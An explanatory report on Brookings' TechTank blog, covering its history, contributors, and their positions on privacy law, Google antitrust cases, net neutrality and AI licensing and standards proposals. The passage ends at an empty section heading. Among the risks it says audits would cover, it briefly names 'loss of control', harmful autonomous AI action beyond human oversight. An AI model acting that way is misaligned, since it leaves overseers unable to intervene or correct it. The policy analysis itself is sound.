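# TechTank, the Brookings Institution's technology policy blog

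## What is TechTank, and who writes it?

TechTank is the technology policy blog of the Center for Technology Innovation (CTI), a research center at the Brookings Institution. Since March 2014 it has published signed, mostly short articles on new technology and the laws that governments pass or propose for it. Brookings is a think tank in Washington that studies public policy and advises policymakers. It has more than 250 experts, according to Brookings' *Experts*, and divides its work among five research programs: Governance Studies, Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, and Brookings Metro.

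CTI is part of Governance Studies. Brookings (2010) announced the center on June 25, 2010, and named Darrell West, a political scientist who already ran Governance Studies, as its founding director. The center planned to study broadband networks, technology in government, privacy and cybersecurity, digital media, health information technology and online education, with the aim of influencing public debate and policymaking. TechTank launched nearly four years later.

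### The launch

The blog opened on March 3, 2014. That day's roundup of new work from Brookings (2014) includes West's introduction.

In Brookings' introductory post, *Announcing TechTank*, West promised to follow developments in science and technology policy and their effects on health care, education, economic development, innovation and governance. The blog would highlight new data and ideas, comment on trends in the United States and abroad, and keep up a conversation about CTI's research. West's premise was that technology can transform society and that government policy can "stifle or strengthen" the benefits, so the practical question was how leaders could get the most good out of it. The post doesn't mention harm that technology might do, unlike the blog's front page in 2026.

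West became editor-in-chief and Joshua Bleiberg became managing editor. Scholars affiliated with CTI were to write the posts, along with experts the editors would invite from universities around the country.

A day later, Benjamin Wittes listed the first three substantive posts in *Welcome TechTank*, a notice on the national security law site Lawfare. West wrote about congressional testimony on wireless technology. Cameron Kerry covered digital trade in the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, an agreement that the United States and the European Union were then negotiating. Walter Valdivia, a CTI fellow who worked on innovation policy, wrote about technology transfer, the process by which universities license their inventions to companies.

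Valdivia's *Technology transfer highly dependent on university resources* is a good example of what the founders had in mind. Valdivia wrote that most universities never land a "blockbuster" patent and that most of their licensing offices cost more than they bring in. Only 37 universities had ranked in the top 20 for licensing revenue over a decade, which Valdivia attributed less to luck than to the resources a university already has. The post gave the public a short version of research that few people outside the field would have opened, and directed readers to a longer Brookings report for the detail.

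### How the blog works

The 2014 arrangement has largely survived. Both resident scholars and nonresident fellows, who hold a Brookings title alongside a main job elsewhere, write for the blog. For instance, Sorelle Friedler, a nonresident senior fellow at CTI, co-wrote an October 2026 post about advertising on ChatGPT. Junior researchers have had a larger role than their titles might suggest. Jack Karsten was both a senior research analyst at the center and the blog's managing editor, according to the Brookings page *Jack Karsten*. The blog has also published invited outsiders since its first year, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci contributed a post on the weaknesses of research that uses social media data.

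Brookings files the posts under "Commentary", its label for short signed opinion or analysis as distinct from its longer research reports. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), a typical recent commentary, opens with three summary points and then makes its argument. Some posts are longer, such as *Is the AI existential threat real* (Brookings, 2026), a roundtable that Brookings estimates takes 31 minutes to read. Its 19 contributors discussed existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of them came from outside CTI, such as Aaron Klein, who holds a chair in Economic Studies.

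Brookings publications carry a standing notice that the views in each are its authors' alone. TechTank therefore has no editorial line like a newspaper's, and a contributor who argues for a new law doesn't speak for anyone else at the center.

CTI has also linked the blog to its events. Brookings' launch-week notice, *TechTank Blog Launches*, also advertised a March 13 panel on mobile health care in China and the United States. Two months later, CTI brought telecommunications executives together to discuss video and mobile content. Benton Institute's summary of the discussion, *How Three Telecomm Leaders See the Future of Mobile, Video, Content Delivery*, told readers to expect a more detailed analysis on TechTank.

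CTI also emails a newsletter every two weeks. The sign-up page, Brookings' *Sign up for updates from the Center for Technology Innovation*, offers analysis of subjects including AI, drones, social media regulation, and algorithmic bias.

The TechTank podcast shares the blog's name but is a separate product. Turner Lee and West (2020), in *Introducing TechTank*, announced it on August 6, 2020 as a joint venture of CTI and Lawfare, which they would moderate. One reason they gave for starting it was that COVID-19 had made an internet connection more important for school, work and medical care. The first episode, a few months after the killing of George Floyd, dealt with racial bias in technology. Its guests, Tom Wheeler and the Brookings scholar Rashawn Ray, discussed bias in the algorithms that companies and public authorities use in hiring, housing and criminal justice. Brookings planned a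 new episode every two weeks. The series was still running in November 2026, when Turner Lee and Dhar (2026), in *Who decides the future of AI?*, discussed how to fund and build AI that serves more people.

### The main authors

Darrell West has been with TechTank longest and has covered the widest range of subjects. Before Brookings, he taught political science at Brown University and directed its Taubman Center for Public Policy. Brookings' *Darrell M. West* lists books on government websites, digital medicine, mobile technology, immigration, automation and disinformation. His 2014 posts covered visas for skilled workers, school technology and a genetic ancestry test, and in April 2026 he wrote about the Artemis II moon mission and the space economy. He no longer directs CTI or Governance Studies, but he remains a senior fellow at CTI and one of TechTank's two editors-in-chief.

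The other is Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who joined Brookings in 2016. She succeeded West as director of CTI on July 1, 2020, as West announced in Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director*, and she still holds the post. She studies who gets access to technology and who loses by it. Earlier, at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later cited in its National Broadband Plan. According to Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee*, she set up the AI Equity Lab in 2023 to work on nondiscriminatory AI, and her book *Digitally Invisible* (2024) is about Americans who lack internet access. Her witness biography for a congressional hearing, *Nicol Turner Lee, Ph.D* (2025), describes TechTank as CTI's "electronic magazine".

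Tom Wheeler ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, helped start several communications companies, and then chaired the FCC, the federal agency that regulates those industries, from 2013 to 2017. Under him, the commission adopted privacy protections for consumers and net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Brookings' page *Tom Wheeler* lists him as a visiting fellow in Governance Studies. His recent posts are mostly about who should write the rules for AI.

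Cameron Kerry, one of the three people who wrote the launch posts, still writes for the blog twelve years later. Before he came to Brookings, he was general counsel of the US Department of Commerce and, for a time, its acting secretary. Brookings' *Meet our experts* lists him as the Ann R. and Andrew H. Tisch Distinguished Visiting Fellow at CTI. He wrote about digital trade in 2014, and in October 2026 he, Brooke Tanner and three others wrote a post about testing AI models.

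Mark MacCarthy is a nonresident senior fellow at the center and writes about the regulation of technology companies. He wrote the July 2026 commentary on a federal AI law with David Beier, a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital. Niam Yaraghi, another nonresident senior fellow, has kept to health care. Two of his 2014 posts, on advertising against the Affordable Care Act and on drug companies' payments to doctors, were among the ten most popular that year. In October 2026 he wrote about hospital cybersecurity.

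### From health care and schools to AI

Yaraghi's constancy is unusual. Brookings' *Top 10 TechTank Posts of 2014* (2014) is the best record of the blog's early mix of topics, and no post on the list is mainly about AI. Two concern health care and two concern technology in schools. The others cover immigration, genetic testing, big data, the politics of young adults, promising inventions, and the copyright in a monkey's selfie. The list includes only the most popular posts, so it favors lighter pieces. The monkey post ranked second, probably for reasons other than readers' interest in copyright law.

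The record for 2026 is fuller. The blog's index page, Brookings' *TechTank*, shows only the four newest items at a time, but three versions of it are available, running to October 5, October 16 and October 26, each overlapping with the next. Together they list nine consecutive items over five weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Authors or speakers | Mainly about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 | A UN satellite proposal | Lauren Tokos | No |
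| September 22 | Existential risk (podcast episode) | West, Wheeler, William Galston | Yes |
| September 23 | Existential risk and regulation | 19 contributors | Yes |
| October 5 | AI agents as "insiders" (podcast episode) | Turner Lee, Camille Stewart Gloster | Yes |
| October 6 | President Trump's AI pact | Wheeler | Yes |
| October 12 | Global governance of AI agents | Landry Signé, Karla Yee Amezaga | Yes |
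| October 16 | How countries evaluate AI models | Tanner, Kerry and three others | Yes |
| October 26 | Hospital cybersecurity | Yaraghi | No |
| October 26 | Advertising on ChatGPT | Friedler, Emma Lurie, Danaé Metaxa | Yes |

Seven of the nine items are about AI, or five of the seven excluding podcast episodes. Five weeks is a short sample, and it fell during a time of public alarm about AI. Protesters gathered outside Downing Street in mid-September, and AI executives met President Trump at the White House at the end of the month. But the proportion was similar on April 8, when three of the four items in *TechTank* were about AI and the other was West's piece on Artemis II.

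Governance has almost entirely displaced the other four subjects that West named in 2014. Most of the AI items are about who should control the technology and by what rules. Yaraghi's post covers health care, but no item in the autumn run is mainly about education. The description at the top of the index page still lists West's five subjects in their original order. The center's profile is similarly dated. Brookings lists ten areas of focus for CTI there, including cloud computing, telemedicine and electronic textbooks, but not AI.

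### What counts as a TechTank post

TechTank posts are hard to tell apart from other Brookings articles. Their web addresses once contained "blog/techtank", but Brookings has since moved them in with the rest of its articles, and Valdivia's launch-week post now has the same kind of address as a paper on tax policy or Taiwan. An old address for the 2020 posts now leads to the current index. The "Commentary" label doesn't distinguish them either, because Brookings also puts it on daily roundups and staff announcements.

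The index page is more reliable, but it shows only four items, so a piece soon drops off it. A dated copy of the page is then the best evidence that the piece was listed. In this report, a "TechTank post" is therefore a piece that either its old address or the blog's index identifies as one. Anything else by a CTI author is "Brookings commentary", even if it resembles a post. Podcast episodes listed in the index are still referred to as episodes of the TechTank podcast.

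Three pieces from 2026 illustrate the rule. *The empty national AI policy framework*, Bill Baer and Wheeler's critique of the Trump administration's AI policy framework, counts as a TechTank post because the April index includes it. Beier and MacCarthy's call for a federal AI law counts as Brookings commentary. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), which warns that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals, also counts as commentary, although Wheeler writes regularly for the blog. The rule is cautious and will probably exclude some pieces that the editors did publish on TechTank, but crediting the blog with work from elsewhere in Brookings would be worse.

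## What have its authors argued on privacy, antitrust and broadband?

By that rule, most of the pieces discussed here are Brookings commentary, because nothing on them now identifies them as TechTank posts. Most of their authors are regular contributors to the blog. Several returned to the same question over years, so readers can compare their proposals or predictions with what Congress and the courts later did.

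### Privacy

The United States has never had a comprehensive federal law on how companies collect and use personal data. Cameron Kerry wants one and has written about each major attempt since 2019.

In late November 2019, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, filed the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, and Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, circulated a rival draft. Kerry compared the two the following week in *Game on*. Both would let people see, correct, delete and transfer the data that companies held about them, and both would limit companies to collecting what they needed for defined purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce either one with help from state attorneys general. Kerry, whom someone on a recent panel had called "ridiculously optimistic" about a privacy law, saw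 enough overlap to hope that one could pass in 2020.

Two disputes stood in the way. One was over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Wicker's draft would have displaced any state law related to data privacy or security, while Cantwell's bill would have displaced only those that directly conflicted with it and let states keep any that protected people more. The other was over whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that violated their rights. Cantwell's bill allowed suits for damages and court orders, and Wicker's draft allowed none.

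American Action Forum's *The latest on federal privacy legislation* summarizes the arguments about a national privacy law. Complying with one national law costs a business less than complying with many state laws, but it has to be strong enough to protect consumers. Private lawsuits raise costs for businesses, but without them enforcement depends on agencies that may have more cases than they can handle.

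Kerry called these the "endgame issues" and thought they were too politically charged to settle before the rest of the law was clear. In *Bridging the gaps* (2020), Kerry, Morris, Turner Lee and colleagues then proposed that federal law displace most comprehensive state privacy laws. In return, people would get strong protections and some right to redress when a company did them substantial harm. Kerry later called this trade a "grand bargain".

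Congress came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. In *Endgame on the narrowing path ahead for privacy legislation*, Kerry wrote that he found the grand bargain in that year's drafts. But Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, never brought the bill to a floor vote because California's leaders objected to its partial preemption of state laws. According to a summary by the Benton Institute, a Brookings commentary from late 2020 had argued that both disputes would be easier to settle if Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, as they did in 2022.

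Kerry then looked for support in the growing concern about AI. In a 2023 TechTank post, he identified 17 House members and three senators who saw a privacy law as a way to deal with AI and other problems, such as TikTok's data collection. He described the post a year later in *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress*.

A second bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, followed in 2024. Cantwell wrote it with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Axios' *Inside the CMR Cantwell data privacy bill* (2024) reported that the draft combined a preemptive federal standard with a right to sue for damages. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, described how the bill failed. Some Republicans opposed a section against discrimination in the use of personal data. After McMorris Rodgers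 removed it, many civil society groups and Democrats withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed private lawsuits, and word came out that Republican leaders wouldn't take up the bill.

In that April 2026 commentary, Kerry discussed a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans had drafted without Democrats. It would broadly preempt state laws and allow no private suits. Companies could collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclosed to consumers. Kerry considered this weak protection because a company can write its privacy policy to cover almost anything.

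| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Could individuals sue? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell bill, 2019 | Only those in direct conflict | Yes | Stalled |
| Wicker draft, 2019 | All on data privacy or security | No | Stalled |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Some | Yes, within limits | Passed in committee, no House vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Most comprehensive privacy laws | Yes, within limits | Collapsed before the full committee voted |
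| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | All relating to its provisions | No | Discussion draft in April 2026 |

Kerry was too hopeful about 2020, but he correctly identified the two disputes that would cause the most trouble. In 2026 he wrote that they had been "the end of the game" for both bipartisan bills. That explanation is slightly incomplete for the 2024 bill, which also lost support over discrimination, a subject Kerry had classed among the "complex issues" in 2019.

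The bargain has also become harder to strike because more members of Congress now have a state law to defend. Kerry counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws by April 2026. He thought a change in party control at the November elections might push both parties to compromise before the new Congress met, but noted that similar incentives had failed before.

### Antitrust

On July 29, 2020, the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified by video to a House subcommittee investigating their market power. Three Brookings authors wrote about the hearing within two weeks.

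Wheeler argued in *Big Tech and antitrust* that the subcommittee had looked at the effects of the companies' power and mostly missed its source, the data they had collected. He compared this data to Rockefeller's oil but thought it more valuable, because a company can reuse it, each use creates more, and one company's use doesn't prevent another's. A startup with a better product than Facebook's would still struggle to sell advertising, because Facebook knew so much about so many people. Wheeler wanted the government to investigate the hoarding of data, and thought American AI would benefit if small companies could use the data too. This is hard to reconcile with Kerry's work on privacy, since the bills Kerry favored would limit how companies share personal data.

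In *Congressional hearing reveals that tech firms will face greater oversight*, West expected the hearing to lead to tougher oversight. He wrote that Congress could well pass national laws on competition, privacy and other subjects in 2021 if Democrats won the presidency and the Senate. Baer, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 2013 to 2016, told readers of *The tech antitrust hearings are over* not to expect quick results. He cited the department's 1998 case against Microsoft, in which a trial court ordered a breakup, an appeals court rejected it, and a new administration settled about three and a half years after the case began. He saw no reason for a case against Google to move faster. He also thought the courts had become too cautious about finding that a company had broken the law.

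Baer's forecast was more accurate. Democrats won the presidency and the Senate. The Judiciary Committees of both chambers approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products, but it never became law. In *History repeats itself*, Wheeler (2022) cited press reports that large technology companies had spent $36 million on advertising against antitrust legislation, and that the Senate majority leader wouldn't bring it to the floor without 60 votes.

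The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, alleging that the company protected its search monopoly with contracts that made Google the default on phones and browsers. *Remedies that can sustain search competition in the DOJ case against Google*, a commentary from the same month, is pessimistic about what a court could do if the government won. It argues that a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser would open some searches to competitors, but that people were used to Google and its results seemed better. European regulators had already made Google offer new Android users a choice of search engines, and Google reported that 97% of them still chose Google. The commentary concludes that someone would have to try one measure after another for years, and that this is a job for a specialist regulator rather than for prosecutors.

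After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, MacCarthy made the case for a regulator in more detail in *Google’s antitrust troubles demonstrate the need for a digital regulator* (2024). His main evidence was the breakup of the Bell telephone system in the 1980s. Splitting up the company wasn't enough to create competition, so the new local companies also had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. The FCC went on supervising the industry for decades. In 2003, for example, it adopted a rule that let people keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers. MacCarthy argued that a judge has no staff to check whether Google has handed over all the data it should, and he dismissed the suggestion that courts could leave the work to a "technical committee".

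Mehta's September 2025 remedies relied on such a committee. He declined to order Google to sell Chrome. He banned exclusive deals for default placement but let Google keep paying for nonexclusive ones, and he ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals.

The early evidence supports MacCarthy. The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google hadn't had to share any data by late May. The committee had not settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for which companies counted as competitors. The unsettled privacy safeguards also show that sharing data conflicts with protecting it in practice.

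Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states object to what Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes as "only modest limits" on Google's contracts. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the department sued.

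### Lawsuits afterward or rules beforehand

Antitrust law mostly works after the fact, or *ex post*. The government has to prove in court that a particular company broke the law, and the remedy binds only that company. Rules set beforehand, or *ex ante*, apply to every company of a certain kind once they take effect, and a regulator can enforce them without first proving that a company harmed competition. The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules of this kind. For example, it requires dominant app stores to let customers use independent payment systems and get apps from rival stores.

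Wheeler and Baer argued for adding rules of this kind to American law in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). Their first complaint was how long the search case was taking. The verdict took almost four years and the remedy another year, and they expected appeals to last until 2027 or 2028.

Wheeler and Baer also argued that the market had changed during the case. Chatbots were not widely available when it began, but Mehta, who wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", gave their arrival as a reason to think that search had become competitive. Wheeler and Baer were unconvinced. Google still had about 90% of the traditional search market in August 2025, and a study that June found that generative AI tools accounted for less than 1% of website traffic.

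Finally, they argued that antitrust law limits a judge to addressing past conduct. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome and other assets partly because Google had not used them to break the law. He could do little to keep the AI market competitive, although his remedy depended on that competition.

In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler argued again in September 2026 that slow enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. Another example came that month in a separate case about Google's advertising business, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to make its products work closely with those of its rivals but declined to break up the business. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had now found Google guilty and left it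 with its "competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government. Federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and they have yet to try their cases against Amazon and Apple.

Those who want rules set in advance disagree about how far they should go. Wheeler and Baer reject the old style of utility regulation, in which officials dictate how a company runs its business, and want flexible standards that focus on results. MacCarthy expects that opening up the market for apps would require extensive supervision and even price regulation. The October 2020 commentary goes further and favors regulating the search monopoly as a public service if competition proves impossible. MacCarthy's version is less appealing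 but probably more realistic, because Wheeler and Baer want rivals to have "open and fair access" to what they need, and a regulator would eventually have to decide what price is fair.

Critics object that regulators also have to predict the future. The National Taxpayers Union (2021) argued that regulators have a terrible record of predicting innovation, and that political pressure makes their predictions worse. Howell (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, argued in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation* that such laws may bring short-term gains but harm innovation in the long term. Another AEI article uses the Google case to argue that fast-moving markets generally solve market power problems on their own.

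Both sides therefore rely on the same event, the appearance of a new kind of competitor to Google between the lawsuit and the remedy. Wheeler and Baer think this shows that courts are too slow, while AEI thinks it shows that the government should have left the market alone. The 2025 market shares favor Wheeler and Baer, since Google had lost very little share despite the new competitor, but those figures are more than a year old and AI products have changed a great deal since. The critics' point about prediction is harder to answer, because a rule written in 2020 would probably have dealt with default search engines and missed chatbots entirely. Even the telephone precedent is mixed. By the October 2020 commentary's own account, decades of FCC effort left Americans with few providers to choose from.

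### Broadband

On broadband, Turner Lee writes mainly about the digital divide, or unequal access to fast internet. Wheeler is better known for net neutrality, which concerns how providers treat people who are already connected. Net neutrality is also an example of a rule set in advance that the United States has tried.

Under Wheeler, the FCC adopted net neutrality rules that banned providers from speeding up or slowing down access to particular sites. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in June 2016. In a statement that Broadband Breakfast published, Wheeler called the ruling a victory for "consumers and innovators".

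The FCC's net neutrality order rested on a classification that a later commission could change. Federal law lets the FCC impose utility-style duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service", and the FCC under Wheeler had classified broadband as a telecommunications service. TechTank covered the dispute at length, and one contributor later republished a series of posts about the original order in *Net neutrality*, as background for the next round of rulemaking.

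*Tangled up in the legal web of net neutrality*, a 2016 Brookings commentary, correctly treated that year's election as decisive. It called any reversal "highly unlikely" if Hillary Clinton won. Donald Trump won, and the FCC dropped the net neutrality rules in 2017. Under President Biden, the FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to restore them in April 2024, according to TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Strikes Down FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules*. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of the law. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to regulate internet providers like a public utility, according to The Week's *Appeals court kills FCC net neutrality rule*.

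AEI's *The Sixth Circuit Strikes Net Neutrality in a Victory for Tech* (2025) welcomed the decision, arguing that it freed internet access from overbearing regulation and that courts, not agencies, should settle what a statute means. Public Knowledge, which supports net neutrality, took the opposite view in *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?* Its main worry was that the FCC had lost most of its jurisdiction over broadband along with the rules.

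The episode weakens the case for setting rules in advance when those rules depend on an agency's interpretation of an old law. Wheeler and Baer want steady guidance for technology markets, but providers faced three reversals in under eight years. The episode does strengthen MacCarthy's argument that Congress should give a regulator explicit authority. A future FCC can't bring net neutrality back with another 3–2 vote unless Congress changes the law or the Supreme Court reads it differently.

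## How do its authors say AI should be regulated?

The contributors who have written most about AI oppose self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules. They disagree about who should write the rules instead and how governments should enforce them. Three of their proposals are detailed enough to compare. All three are Brookings commentary rather than TechTank posts, but Wheeler or MacCarthy contributed to each.

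### Standards under government supervision

The earliest proposal, *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, July 2024), appeared while the FTC and the Justice Department were investigating whether deals involving AI companies broke antitrust law. Wheeler and Blair Levin, who had directed the FCC's National Broadband Plan, supported the investigations but also wanted competitors to work together on safety. They asked the government to make clear that it allowed and expected this cooperation.

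They argued that a voluntary safety code is only as strong as the company that does the least, and that nobody can enforce it. They proposed instead that companies and civil society groups write safety standards under government supervision and revise them as AI changed, much as mobile phone standards had moved from 1G to 5G. The market would reward companies that exceeded the minimum, and violators would face penalties.

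Wheeler and Levin had two existing bodies in mind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces an industry code on parts of the financial industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-led body under a federal energy regulator, writes rules to prevent blackouts. NERC's history supports their argument. Its standards were voluntary until the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people, led Congress to make them mandatory.

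To keep a safety group from becoming a cartel, Wheeler and Levin would let companies share safety information but not prices or business plans. Their precedent was a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies could issue similar guidance for AI quickly, but it would only remove companies' worry about antitrust law. Enforceable standards would probably need a law, and Wheeler and Levin didn't name an agency to take the SEC's role.

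Wheeler returned to the idea after the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France, where the heads of AI companies met with heads of government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler called the offer self-serving because the companies wanted to avoid different rules in every country. He still advised the G7 to accept it if governments and civil society joined the process and compliance was mandatory.

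Wheeler also wanted "behavioral standards" for how companies use their control of models, computing power and the software that gives access to both. Industry standards are usually technical, like the Model Context Protocol, which standardizes how AI models connect to outside tools. Under a behavioral standard, a dominant company might have to let independent developers connect their applications to its models, and auditors would check that it did. The plan is mostly meant to limit market power, and Wheeler doesn't discuss biological weapons or loss of human control in it.

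For enforcement, he pointed to two international bodies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and blacklists countries that don't comply. The Basel Committee writes standards for banks, and national regulators enforce its capital requirements.

Neither the FATF model nor the Basel model would be easy to apply to AI. FATF blacklists countries, not companies, and a listed country has trouble doing business with foreign banks. Wheeler doesn't say what a blacklisted country or AI company would lose under his plan. The Basel rules work because national bank regulators already have legal power over banks. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so Wheeler's international plan would probably need an American law first.

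### Licenses based on audits

Beier and MacCarthy propose such a law. They think international agreements are years away, so Congress has to act first. They would require a license for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To get one, a company would need an audit by an independent body approved by the government. A neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would set the audit standards with advice from companies, academics and civil society. Serious violations would bring civil and criminal penalties.

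If the government didn't object to an audit within a fixed time, approval would be automatic. Beier and MacCarthy take this from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, under which companies planning a large merger notify the government and can usually go ahead once a waiting period ends. They don't say how long the period should be for AI. The government can still sue over a merger after the period ends, and a licensing law would need to give it a similar power in case a danger came to light later.

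The audits would cover three "material" risks:

- cybersecurity, including automated attacks on critical infrastructure
- biological weapons and new viruses
- loss of control, which they define as harmful autonomous action by AI without meaningful human oversight or a way to intervene

Beier and MacCarthy criticize the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order for using computing power thresholds, which they consider arbitrary, to decide which models to regulate. Their own plan also needs a test of which models count as frontier AI, but they don't offer one.

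The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would require third-party audits and treat companies that develop models differently from those that deploy them. Beier and MacCarthy see this distinction as a loophole, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both. They would apply the law to whoever provides a model to the public.

They also want to limit the president's power over AI exports. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Beier and MacCarthy call this a "kill switch" and blame the administration's unchecked authority over export controls. They argue that a licensing law would have little effect if officials could still use that authority however they liked.

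Beier and MacCarthy try to avoid the dispute over preemption that sank the federal privacy bills. Under their proposal, federal law would displace state law on existential risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, while states would keep their laws on consumer protection, local data privacy and liability for harm. Loss of control is one of the three risks the audits would cover, but it isn't among the subjects reserved for the federal government, so states could apparently write their own rules on it. The federal law would probably displace parts of an Illinois law that they praise as the first to require annual third-party audits of large models.

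| Proposal | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Penalty | What do states keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and Levin, 2024 | Companies and civil society, under government supervision | Government and others together | Unspecified penalties | Not discussed |
| Wheeler, July 2026 | Companies, civil society and governments | Auditors, with governments overseeing the process | Comparable to FATF blacklisting or bank regulation | Not settled, though he calls companies' concern about conflicting rules legitimate |
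| Beier and MacCarthy, July 2026 | A neutral agency such as NIST, with outside advice | Approved independent auditors | Civil and criminal penalties | Everything except existential risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks |

Beier and MacCarthy's plan is the most complete and the closest to what legislators are considering. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* reports that some state laws, and a federal blueprint called the FRONTIER Act, name independent organizations as verifiers of AI. Fathom campaigns for this approach, so it has an interest in presenting it as the coming standard. But the largest companies have also moved toward it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law.

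### Capture, delay and cost

Support from the companies is also a reason for suspicion. All three proposals depend on the companies' expertise, which could lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The authors' main answer is to include civil society. Wheeler also warns against limiting the process to technical matters, which he thinks the companies would prefer because they would appear accountable without being so.

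Outsiders can restrain the companies only if they can check what the companies tell them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law doubted that they could. He told a panel that only people with enough computing power could do the research needed to hold AI labs accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). None of the three proposals includes public money for that computing power.

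Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. Beier and MacCarthy recommend learning from accounting, but they don't say who would choose and pay the auditors. Accounting is a mixed precedent, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Even independent auditors need more than access. By September 2026, leading AI companies had promised to give outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful.

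Critics of licensing also worry about delay. Beier and MacCarthy propose automatic approval, which would stop officials from holding up a model indefinitely. But it would also let a dangerous model through if the agency couldn't check the audit in time, which is more likely if it lacks the computing power that Frazier considered necessary for such work. Wheeler and Levin rely instead on standards that industry can update as the technology changes. Their comparison with mobile phones raises doubts about whether standards could keep up, because each generation of phone standards lasted about ten years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

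Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the market, because large companies can pay for audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. Requiring licenses only for frontier AI would avoid much of this problem, since few small companies build such models. However, a rule that covers whoever provides a model to the public could apply to a small company that hosts a powerful model someone else has released for download. Beier and MacCarthy don't discuss that case. Wheeler's behavioral standards would help small companies more, by giving them better access to models and computing power.

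### Bias and the role of the states

Beier and MacCarthy's list for auditors doesn't include discrimination, which is Turner Lee's main concern about AI. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she says that much of the bias in AI comes from the data developers use to train it. For example, an AI tool is more likely to misdiagnose Black patients if its training data includes too few of them.

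Turner Lee's most detailed example was a tool that a local government used to screen reports of child neglect. It flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for mandatory investigation, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings about a third of the time. The example supports her demand for human oversight, since the social workers evidently noticed many questionable ratings, but it doesn't show that oversight is enough. She also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

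She wanted people to oversee automated decisions, companies to disclose them, and auditors to be able to examine them. She also asked Congress to act on data privacy and consumer protection. Laws against discrimination in housing, credit and employment already apply to AI, but she thought challenges to the independence of federal agencies would make those laws harder to enforce.

Turner Lee therefore opposed a pause on state AI laws. By her count, 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI measures between January and September 2025. State officials were also applying older laws to AI. That July, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company over claims that its automated lending models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students.

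Beier and MacCarthy's narrow preemption would not affect cases like this one, so the two approaches are compatible, but their priorities differ. Beier and MacCarthy would build a new federal system for rare disasters and leave everyday discrimination to existing law, but Turner Lee thinks the federal part of that law is getting weaker.

### Many evaluators or one?

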